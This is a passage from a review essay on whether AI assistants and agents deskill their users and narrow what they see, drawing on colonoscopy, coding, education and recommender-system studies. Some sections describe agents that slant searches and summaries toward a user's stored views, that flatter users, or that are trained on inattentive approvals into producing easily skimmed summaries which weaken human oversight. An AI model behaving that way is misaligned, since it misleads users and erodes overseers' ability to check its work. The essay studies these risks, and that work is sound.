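A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished games could also not have told the beginners from the experts among agent users. Among chatbot users, students with higher scores on the background quiz built better games. Among agent users, quiz scores made little difference to the quality of the game, though they still predicted how well students understood their code.

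Students who pasted in the instructions as their prompt or automatically accepted the agent's edits understood less. But they chose to work that way, so these habits may not have caused their weaker understanding.

### Doctors in Poland and Norway

These experiments involve unfamiliar tasks and brief sessions. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors doing their normal work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared only examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three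 months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study took place inside a randomised trial in which the tool, once introduced, was switched on or off at random according to the examination date. But the comparison that suggests deskilling is between earlier and later patients, who were not randomly assigned to those groups. Anything else that changed at the clinics over those months could have caused the fall.

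The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would tend to raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. Grouping patients only as over 60 or not may leave some of the age difference uncorrected. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

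The doctors were also busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. He suggested that fatigue or lack of time could explain the result. The later figure excludes the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the tool arrived, so the increase was probably larger. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decline appeared in several clinics and among most of the doctors. This makes a problem at a single clinic a less likely explanation, but a heavier workload could have affected all the clinics.

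Another objection, weaker than it looks, is that other measures didn't clearly fall. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the main measure, and this fall is harder to confirm statistically because the number varies more from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed even a large change in how many the doctors found.

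The study included only 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and Osmani doubted that they could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable tool spend less effort searching for growths and more on other parts of the examination. If they keep that habit when they don't have the tool, they will miss more growths even though they still have the skill to find them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

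Mori also worked on a larger Norwegian trial, which found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

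| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. The Polish estimate of a 31% fall is outside that range, but a smaller fall remains possible.

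The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their last phase began long after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear over time once the tool is gone. That would point to a change in attention rather than a lost skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool, since they found no more growths with it than without it.

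Even a temporary effect would matter to patients examined while the AI was off. It could also distort trials of the AI, as Budzyń and colleagues note, because a tool looks more useful if the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The nine main studies Sánchez appraised did not include the Norwegian trial.

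### When the benefit remains

The clearest evidence that people can keep some of what they gain from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems on average. When it broke down, those who had been using it still performed better than they had before it was introduced. The outages were accidents rather than planned tests, but they happened during ordinary work and after longer use than in any of the short laboratory trials.

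These workers read the suggestions and decided whether to send them, so they saw examples of good replies all day. They would lose that experience if an agent answered customers itself. The study therefore supports assistants that keep people in the conversation, but it provides little evidence about agents that take over the conversation.

Other gains disappeared when the AI was taken away. Shen and Tamkin cite experiments in which people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better on later tasks without it. They also cite consultants without technical training whose data analysis improved with AI, but who couldn't keep up the improvement once they lost access to it. These people failed to learn from the AI, but they didn't necessarily become worse than before.

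Research on calculators is another reason to be cautious about predicting decline. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also point out that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the user to decide what to calculate, while generative AI can do the reasoning as well, and this difference may matter.

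### From minutes to months

Studies that follow people for months tend to measure opinions rather than skills. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five engineers, all using AI coding assistants, answered both times. Most reported spending less time on nearly every kind of development task, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Checking took up a larger share of their work. The survey also included questions about skills, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

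This supports the claim that people practise less, which is one step in the argument for deskilling. It doesn't show whether checking code is enough to maintain the ability to write it, which is the main uncertainty in the simple model of decay. Asking people about their skill would not have settled this either, because they could misjudge it, just as developers misjudged their speed in an experiment that Vella and Blincoe cite. Those developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

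Even short trials can test cause and effect in a way that a survey can't. The fractions and Trio trials assigned AI access at random, so the differences between whole groups are good evidence that access caused lower scores. The trials also show that good work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone has learned. This should apply to agents too, since an agent's user can contribute even less to the finished work.

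It is unclear whether the effects grow with repeated use. The 6-point fall in the better fractions trial can't simply be multiplied by the number of times someone uses AI, because that would imply they could solve no problems at all after 13 sessions. The loss might level off, or disappear by the next morning. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know how long the effect lasts. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later, but that again concerns learning new material rather than keeping an old skill.

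Delegating to an agent for months could cause a larger or smaller loss than these trials found. People in the fractions trial had to start the next problem as soon as the AI was removed. Someone who delegates bookkeeping to an agent may not try it alone for a year, which leaves much more time to forget. But she may also keep practising related skills in the rest of her work, or take back the tasks she cares about. If she has to do the books herself again, she will probably have a day to refresh her memory, whereas people in the trial had only three problems, which they could skip.

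## Which lost skills matter, and how can they be kept?

People have given up many skills without much regret. Model T owners often had to set the ignition timing by ear, and sailors once steered by the stars. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (2025), uses examples like these to argue that most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Individuals lost some skill each time, but overall performance improved.

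Specialisation supports his case. The philosopher Hilary Putnam remarked that he could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other people could tell them apart. No one person knows how to make a pencil from scratch, since it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. Someone who leaves her tax return to an AI agent may be no more helpless than someone who leaves it to an accountant, and few people would say the accountant's client has lost anything important.

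On this view, capability belongs to a person and a reliable tool together, and the useful comparison is between people who use AI and people who don't. Appiah compares the six-point fall in the Polish colonoscopy study with pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI raised detection by roughly 20%. Suppose a clinic's doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before using AI, as the Polish clinics did, and now find them in 34.1% with the tool and 22.4% without it. The clinic detects more than it used to if it uses the tool in more than about 51% of examinations. But the 20% may be too high if the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some of their skill.

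In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis. As *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises it, a notebook or calculator can count as part of a person's mind if it is reliably available, consistently used and well integrated with her own thinking. On this view, a skill she hands to an agent that meets those conditions is still hers. Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI, but he also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of checking that handing over some thinking improves people's own.

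The historical record also supports the optimists. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, say that the many false alarms since then should make us less confident in any new alarm. They add that agents may be different, because earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted thoughts, while AI can replace the reasoning itself. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) draws a similar distinction and attributes the danger to "unstructured delegation" rather than to deskilling itself.

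### When a loss matters

One reason to keep a skill is that the tool that replaces it may fail or disappear. Appiah accepts this for what he calls reserve skills, which people seldom need but must have when something goes wrong. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because it feared an enemy could jam GPS. Most sailors will never use it, but a few who can may be enough to guide a fleet if GPS fails.

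More reliable agents weaken this reply, but only if the concern is malfunction. The Finnish accountants' program had worked well for years, and they discovered what they had forgotten when their company replaced it. A supplier can also raise its prices or shut down. More people need to keep a skill in reserve when many tools could fail together. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, that dependence on a few underlying AI models creates a single point of failure. A handful of experts could help one firm through an outage, but they couldn't help every firm at once.

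Someone must also be able to judge the agent's work. Appiah describes an experiment in which people and a program sorted pictures of similar birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were better at sorting the birds, and the two together did better than either alone. The program was better at spotting fake reviews, and people made the joint result worse by overruling it too often. A human check therefore helps only if the human is good at the task, and as agents improve, there will be more tasks in which human checks make the result worse.

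Judging work may not require the ability to do it. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert, the "AI orchestrator", who assesses work that she may be unable to produce herself. Film directors already judge performances that they may be unable to give. The need for human judges shrinks quickly for tasks that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. It shrinks less where success depends on what the user wants. Even if an agent produces logos reliably, somebody still has to decide which one is right for the company.

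Experts start as novices, and novices learn by doing routine tasks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that these narrow, repetitive tasks are the most likely to go to agents first. Rousse and Scapini say that AI already appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people develop the judgement needed to guide it. More reliable agents make this problem worse at first, because employers have less reason to pay a beginner. The problem goes away only if agents become so good that experts aren't needed either. A firm that stops training juniors now may not find out for fifteen years whether it needed the experts they would have become.

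Finally, people may value some abilities for their own sake. Appiah worries most about "constitutive de-skilling", the erosion of judgement, imagination and empathy, abilities he regards as part of being human. Avigail Ferdman, a research fellow at the Technion in Israel, singles out the capacity to will, because people need it to cultivate their other capacities. Making AI reliable does not address this worry and may make it worse, since people have more reason to defer to an adviser that is nearly always right.

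*AI as IA* (2025) gives two answers to critics of delegation. The first is that people don't value making every decision they face, so they lose little by handing over the dull ones. The second is that an AI adviser's reasoning may count as the user's own, as part of an extended mind. In the paper's example, a man called Theodore carries an AI adviser everywhere and accepts its moral advice without hesitation. The first answer is convincing for decisions such as choosing a broadband supplier. The second is hard to accept, because Theodore would meet the conditions for an extended mind by never questioning the advice, which is what the critics fear.

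Probably only a few skills are worth keeping for their own sake. In Communications of the ACM, Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University listed verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information as "non-negotiable" because people must be able to account for their actions. Even these skills, then, matter partly because people need to exercise judgement. The case for keeping most other skills rests on what could go wrong without them.

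### Could shared knowledge run down?

A lost skill can harm the person who delegates or her employer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model, with no data of its own, to describe how it could also harm everyone else.

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how much risk she is willing to take. Learning takes effort and produces both kinds at once. An investor who studies her options works out what suits her and adds a little to what everyone knows about investing. That addition is too small to benefit her, so she studies only to improve her own decision.

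An AI agent then advises her about her own situation. The more accurate the advice, the less she gains from studying, so she studies less. Her decision may well be better than before. But everyone else is studying less too, and general knowledge needs constant renewal because new financial products and diseases keep appearing. As general knowledge declines, learning about one's own situation becomes less useful, so the next generation makes even less effort.

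The model tracks shared knowledge with one equation:

1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + s

Here X is the precision of shared knowledge now (a higher X means smaller errors), X′ is its precision in the next generation, c is how much the current generation's learning adds to X, and s is how much the world changes in between. Suppose s is 0.1. If X is 5 and people add 5, X stays at 5. If good advice halves what they add to 2.5, X falls to about 4.3 in the next generation and would eventually settle at 3.9. In the model, X falls further because effort drops again as X declines.

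Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how much people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical value is 4. At that value, people reduce their effort by about a third when the reward for each unit of effort falls by 10% (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34).

| Accuracy of the AI's advice | Elasticity below 4 | Elasticity above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Shared knowledge settles at a lower level | It survives if it starts high enough, and otherwise collapses |
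| Very high | It settles at a level ever closer to zero as accuracy rises | It collapses from any starting point |

Under fairly mild conditions, making AI advice more accurate raises people's long-run welfare up to a point, then lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a rule that makes the advice less accurate. If shared knowledge is already low, the regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow it again with a permanent limit on its accuracy. Better ways to pool what people learn, such as improved public forums, always raise welfare in the basic model.

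These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that advice about a person's situation is worth nothing without general knowledge, which fits a doctor interpreting a recommendation better than a traveller whose agent books the flight. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the assumption that generations don't overlap and that everyone within a generation is identical. Older people who pass on what they know could slow the decline, and so could a minority who enjoy learning for its own sake.

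The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as with mathematical proofs. When they extend the model to include such discoveries, shared knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. The extension holds the AI's discoveries fixed while its advice improves. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, the two grow together and shared knowledge can rise. Their version seems closer to how the technology has developed, since the same advances often make AI better at both.

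Nobody has measured the elasticity either. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, because licensing, legal liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine gives good answers. A summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the model, likewise says that AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it where training is mandatory. To estimate the elasticity, Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how much staff contribute to shared repositories and documentation as their firms adopt AI at different times.

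The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis instead of stopping, and the evidence concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. A more distinctive prediction of the model is that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. If the advice keeps improving in those fields for long enough, the model is probably wrong about them.

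Kallel and El Louadi think a limit on accuracy is politically unworkable because no company wants to make its product worse and no country wants to go first. They would rather improve how people pool knowledge, and AI could help by turning a programmer's one-off fix into documentation that others can use.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) base a broader criticism of how companies build agents on the need for competent judges. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that current designs rely on human oversight but also undermine it, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

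An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, checking results and foreseeing harm. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than she can read them. After enough requests for approval, she stops looking closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The user also gets less practice in the work itself, as Bainbridge's operators did.

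Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate or retrain an agent. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training can produce more of them, which makes users even less likely to check carefully.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users can evaluate a search result in their own time, but have to authorise an agent's actions as it works. They accept that better explanations would help, but say that users seldom read them closely and that the explanations can be wrong. They also accept that better-aligned agents might need less oversight, but reply that safety rules require it now and that approval from inattentive users is a poor signal for aligning agents. This last reply is persuasive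 about current agents, but it would be much weaker if serious errors became very rare.

Approval fatigue and the volume of material are good reasons to accept their view that current agents are hard to supervise. The evidence is weaker for their claim that supervising agents damages the ability to supervise. It comes mainly from older automation, studies of chatbots, developers' accounts of their own experience and the small brain-activity study of essay writers. Researchers could test this claim by planting errors, as Gan and Gan propose, and comparing how well people catch them before and after months of supervising an agent.

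### Keeping the skill, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to attempt the task first and consult the AI afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment gives this some support, since people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more. But they chose how long to wait, so the waiting itself may not have caused the improvement. A full attempt also takes time, and for a two-hour task it would cancel most of the benefit of delegating. A quicker version is to write down only the main decision, such as which supplier to choose and why, and compare it with the agent's choice. Users may resist even that. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people have a lower opinion of systems that reduce overreliance.

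Guided help has better experimental support, at least for learners. Appiah describes a randomised trial in a large Harvard physics course, where students learned one lesson from a skilled instructor in an active class and another from an AI tutor that gave hints and broke problems into steps. They learned more with the tutor and took less time. The guided tutor in Bastani's study only avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot did. Appiah notes that the Harvard students faced supervised exams, which gave them a reason to use the tutor well.

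Guidance can therefore be faster than conventional teaching, but it is usually slower than having the AI do the work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who asked only about concepts took 13% longer on average than those who had the assistant write everything, but scored much higher on the quiz. That would be worth the extra time for anyone who needs the knowledge later, if the difference in scores also appears in larger groups assigned at random.

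People who already have a skill need practice more than guidance. Mitchell and colleagues propose that workers regularly do their underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. Appiah suggests drills like pilots' simulator sessions, in which staff have to challenge the machine. A team that does one task in ten by hand gives up about a tenth of the time the agent would have saved. With that much practice, and the illustrative figures in the simple model of decay, skill would settle at a tenth of its original level. Real skills may decline far less than that, but no trial has yet established how much practice an agent's user needs.

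Employers could test reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The test takes little time and gives reviewers some practice in finding mistakes. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge performance.

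Tomašev and colleagues would build practice into the system that allocates work. It would occasionally give people tasks that an agent could have done, purely to maintain their skills. For junior staff, it would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that. Agents would supply templates and do part of the work, then withdraw this support as the person improved. Experts would have to explain their judgements or list ways a plan might fail. The researchers say this approach would introduce "minor inefficiencies" but give no figures, and their framework is a proposal rather than a trial.

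Leaving these choices entirely to learners is risky because they may misjudge their own abilities. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had examined simulated patients. Students who overrate themselves are likely to hand over work they can't yet check. Tsim and colleagues propose training students to sort tasks before they start, reserving some for learning from human experts. A supervisor who assigned the tasks would rely less on students' self-assessment, but would need time to learn each student's abilities.

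Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many verification requests start approving them automatically. They propose letting low-risk tasks run without interruption and requiring a written justification or manual work only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This saves time but removes the routine cases on which people used to practise, so people would also need scheduled practice.

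Each of these remedies takes time now, but the benefit comes later, often to someone else. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent financial incentive for AI companies to encourage people to use their products less, and they call for information campaigns and regulation. They also searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Ten dealt with threats to users' cognition or mental health, and none with deskilling. Employers have more to gain from keeping people skilled than AI companies do, since they suffer when their staff can't catch an error. But trained juniors can leave for a competitor that didn't pay for their practice, so even a far-sighted employer may provide too little of it.

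## How could an agent narrow what its user sees?

Software that shows people only what already suits them is now a worry, but it was first presented as a benefit. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the MIT advocate of agents who clashed with Lanier, imagined a newspaper called "The Daily Me". An agent would go through every newswire, newspaper and broadcast and produce an edition for a single reader.

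The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned against this idea in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that a democracy needs citizens to come across material they didn't choose in advance and to have some experiences in common, and that a perfected Daily Me would deprive them of both. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) summarises his prediction as one of "echo chambers" in which people mostly meet opinions like their own.

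In Sunstein's account, readers do much of the filtering. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser put more of the blame on software that filters without users asking it to. During the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, he had two friends search Google for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Pariser also noticed that his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed because, he thought, he clicked more often on liberal friends' links.

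Echo chambers and filter bubbles are hard to tell apart. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) point out in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* that in both, people would see and choose a lot of material that fits their politics. To find out whether the software or the user is responsible, researchers have to record what people were shown as well as what they chose.

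### How the loop works

Pariser describes a feedback loop in which a person's past choices determine what the system shows her. She can choose only from what it shows, and the system learns from those choices.

Suppose a reader spends 60% of her reading time on topic A and 40% on topic B. Each week the system gives each topic space in proportion to the square of its share of her reading the week before, which favours whatever she reads most. In the first week, topic A gets 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, of the space. If she then reads the topics in the proportions she is offered, A gets 84% the following week and 96% the week after.

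| Week | Space by squared shares | Space by simple shares | Squared shares, but a fifth of the space always split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 60% | 80% |
| Eventually | 100% | 60% | 89% |

The reader starts with the same habits in all three columns, so the outcome depends on the design. A system that matches her past shares doesn't narrow what she sees. Reserving a fifth of the space stops B from disappearing, but A still ends up far above 60%. The system would have to split more than half of the space evenly before A moved back towards 50%.

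The example also assumes that she takes whatever she is given. A reader who seeks out B whenever it appears would slow the loop or reverse it. For this reason, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, judge a bubble by whether people can get out when they try. They had a language model play 200 users of film and book recommendation systems for eight rounds. In one run the simulated users tried to broaden their tastes, and in another they relied on the recommendations. The researchers divided the number of categories shown in the first run by the number shown in the second. A result close to 1 means that trying to get out hardly helps.

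Feng and colleagues found that the more accurately a system predicted tastes, the harder it tended to be to escape. Mixing in a few random recommendations did little to help, so a small reserved share like the one in the table may not help much either. Real people may behave differently from a language model told to be adventurous.

### What an agent adds to a feed

A feed puts posts in order, but its user still scrolls, skips and clicks. An agent can take over those steps too. Suppose a shopkeeper asks her agent for a briefing on the council's plan to close her street to cars. The agent has a note in its memory that she opposed a similar plan two years ago, so it might search for "street closures harm to shops" rather than "street closures effect on trade". It opens eight of the 60 results, summarises five of those in a page, and doesn't mention the rest.

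A small bias at each step adds up. Suppose that half of the relevant material supports the user's view, and that supporting material is 1.5 times as likely as opposing material to be kept at each of three steps: the search, the choice of sources and the summary. The supporting share rises from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. A feed narrows what someone sees over many rounds of clicks, but the agent in this example does it within a single request.

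The agent's memory can then preserve this bias in later searches. If the shopkeeper thanks the agent and writes an objection to the council, the agent may record her views with more certainty and base its next search on that record. Lanier's "cartoon model" of the user would reinforce itself in this way. She also has fewer chances to correct it, because she can't click on an article that the agent never showed her. Someone scrolling through a feed might click on an unexpected post and so give the system evidence of a wider interest.

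On the other hand, she can tell an agent in plain words what she wants, which few feeds allow. If she asks for the best case for the closure, a capable agent can find it in minutes. An agent can also read far more than she would, so even a biased selection may contain more opposing material than she would have found alone.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research make the most developed argument that agents could isolate their users. They expect future agents to remember users for years and anticipate their needs. Such an agent might aim for "cognitive ease" and give its user only the most efficient path to an answer, cutting out the detours through which people discover things they weren't looking for. To protect her attention, it might also withhold information it considers too complex, distressing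 or irrelevant for her. She could end up in an "epistemic silo", where she never meets views outside her usual range. If the agent also flatters her, it would confirm her existing biases.

This argument combines two causes of narrowing. An agent needs some picture of its user to hide material they would find distressing or unwelcome, but even an agent with no memory would cut out detours for anyone who asked for a quick answer. Turning off personalisation would therefore address only part of the problem.

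Marchal and colleagues describe silos as a possibility but don't measure them. They also describe how an agent could do the opposite, by noticing gaps in what its user knows, pointing out new information that contradicts something she believes, and showing her material she would not have looked for. An agent needs a record of what is familiar to someone before it can choose something unfamiliar, so the same memory could be used to narrow or widen what she sees.

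*Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, reports on an Oxford symposium held in the summer of 2025. Participants thought it helpful for a system to know a person's diet and price range when it looks for a restaurant. They worried more about personalizing political and scientific information, because people also need uncomfortable facts and some shared account of reality. They thought agents could narrow what people see more than feeds do, because agents act in the user's place and developers usually reward them for satisfying her.

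Summaries also hide where information came from. One speaker asked an AI model whether they could bring cured ham and chorizo home from Spain, and it confidently said they could. Only the search results underneath showed that temporary restrictions were in force and that the model had relied on outdated pages. A summary can also hide political slant, since the reader may not see which outlet made a claim. But participants also described using AI to compare how several newspapers covered a story, and to search thousands of pages with a link from each claim to the original passage. Simon and colleagues were recording opinions rather than reporting research.

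### Separate bubbles or the same view for everyone

Suppose there are ten news outlets and every agent uses three of them. Each user then sees only three outlets through their agent, whether or not other agents use the same ones. Users live in separate bubbles if their agents pick different outlets, but if all the agents pick the same three, users share their sources and nobody sees the other seven.

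Marchal and colleagues treat this second outcome, homogenisation, as a separate risk to society. If developers train most agents on overlapping data and for similar goals, the agents may converge on the same ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. Views outside the mainstream would then become harder to find, whatever the user's politics. Homogenisation would meet only one of Sunstein's two requirements, because people who all get the same briefing would have plenty in common but few unplanned encounters.

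Evidence of personal bubbles can therefore be evidence against homogenisation, and vice versa. If an agent gives a socialist and a conservative the same sources, for example, that suggests homogenisation rather than personal bubbles. Comparing sources alone could also miss a mixture of the two, in which agents draw on the same few outlets but slant each summary towards its reader.

### What search engines and feeds showed people

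Researchers have had more than a decade to test Pariser's claim on the systems he wrote about. Flaxman and colleagues studied three months of browsing records from 2013 for about 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who voted Republican in the previous presidential election. Among the most popular outlets, scores ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. The researchers then estimated the typical difference in score between the outlets read by two randomly chosen people, for each way of reaching an article.

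| Route to the article | Distance between readers, news reports | Distance between readers, opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| News aggregator | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Going directly to the outlet | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Readers were furthest apart when they used search engines and social media, as Pariser would have expected. But they also saw more from the other side that way than by going directly to news outlets. People who go direct tend to visit only a few sites, and 78% of the people in the study got most of their news from a single publication. Still, under 20% of the partisan articles people read came from the other side, whichever route they used.

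The aggregator in the study, Google News, personalised its results but had the lowest distances, so personalisation doesn't have to drive people apart. The effects were also limited because opinion pieces made up only 6% of the political and general news people read, and people reached most articles of both kinds directly. In Messy Matters' *Popping the Filter Bubble*, Goel wrote that the research was prompted by a puzzle, because laboratory studies supported the theory but popular news sites carried little niche or extreme political content.

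Browsing records don't include the search results a user was shown but didn't click. Flaxman and colleagues noted that people might also influence their results through their wording, for example by searching for "obamacare" instead of "health care reform". Robertson and colleagues captured the unclicked results too, using a browser extension that saved the Google results pages shown to 276 volunteers in 2018 and 459 in 2020. They scored news sites from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (only by Republicans) and compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

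| | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google displayed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people clicked on | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in what people visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. Differences in users' demographics and search terms largely explained the small gap in results. Robertson and colleagues concluded that Google Search did not create filter bubbles in this setting, although people's own choices suggested some echo chambers. They also cite earlier audits in which Google returned much the same outlets for a given set of searches, mostly mainstream national ones. Those results are further evidence against personal bubbles, but also a sign of homogenisation.

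These results don't settle the question for agents, because an agent takes over the two steps where users' choices made the difference, writing the search terms and deciding which results to open. A user's briefing could resemble the bottom row of the table if the agent imitates her past choices, or the top row if it ignores them. Finding out which is closer requires measurements on AI assistants themselves.

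Facebook users saw more one-sided material than Google users did. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources. But political content and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. People choose their own friends and pages, so these figures don't show how much of the one-sidedness came from the algorithm.

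Switching the algorithm off is a better test of that. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first. On Facebook, people then saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which suggests that the algorithm had been narrowing their feeds. But on both platforms, they also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources.

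X's feed algorithm had a different effect, shifting feeds towards conservative posts whatever the user's politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that the same people would see with and without the algorithm in 2023. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. If it had simply matched people's politics, it would not have raised that share for Democrats. However, it did narrow feeds in some ways, by favouring political activists from each user's own side and cutting posts from news organisations by 58%.

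Gauthier and colleagues also found some of the best evidence for the loop. They randomly assigned some users of the chronological feed to switch to the algorithmic one for seven weeks. By the end, 11.7% of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, so the algorithm would have kept influencing what they saw even after they turned it off. An agent's stored notes could have a similar lasting effect, because they remain after the searches that produced them.

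### Whether it changed what people thought

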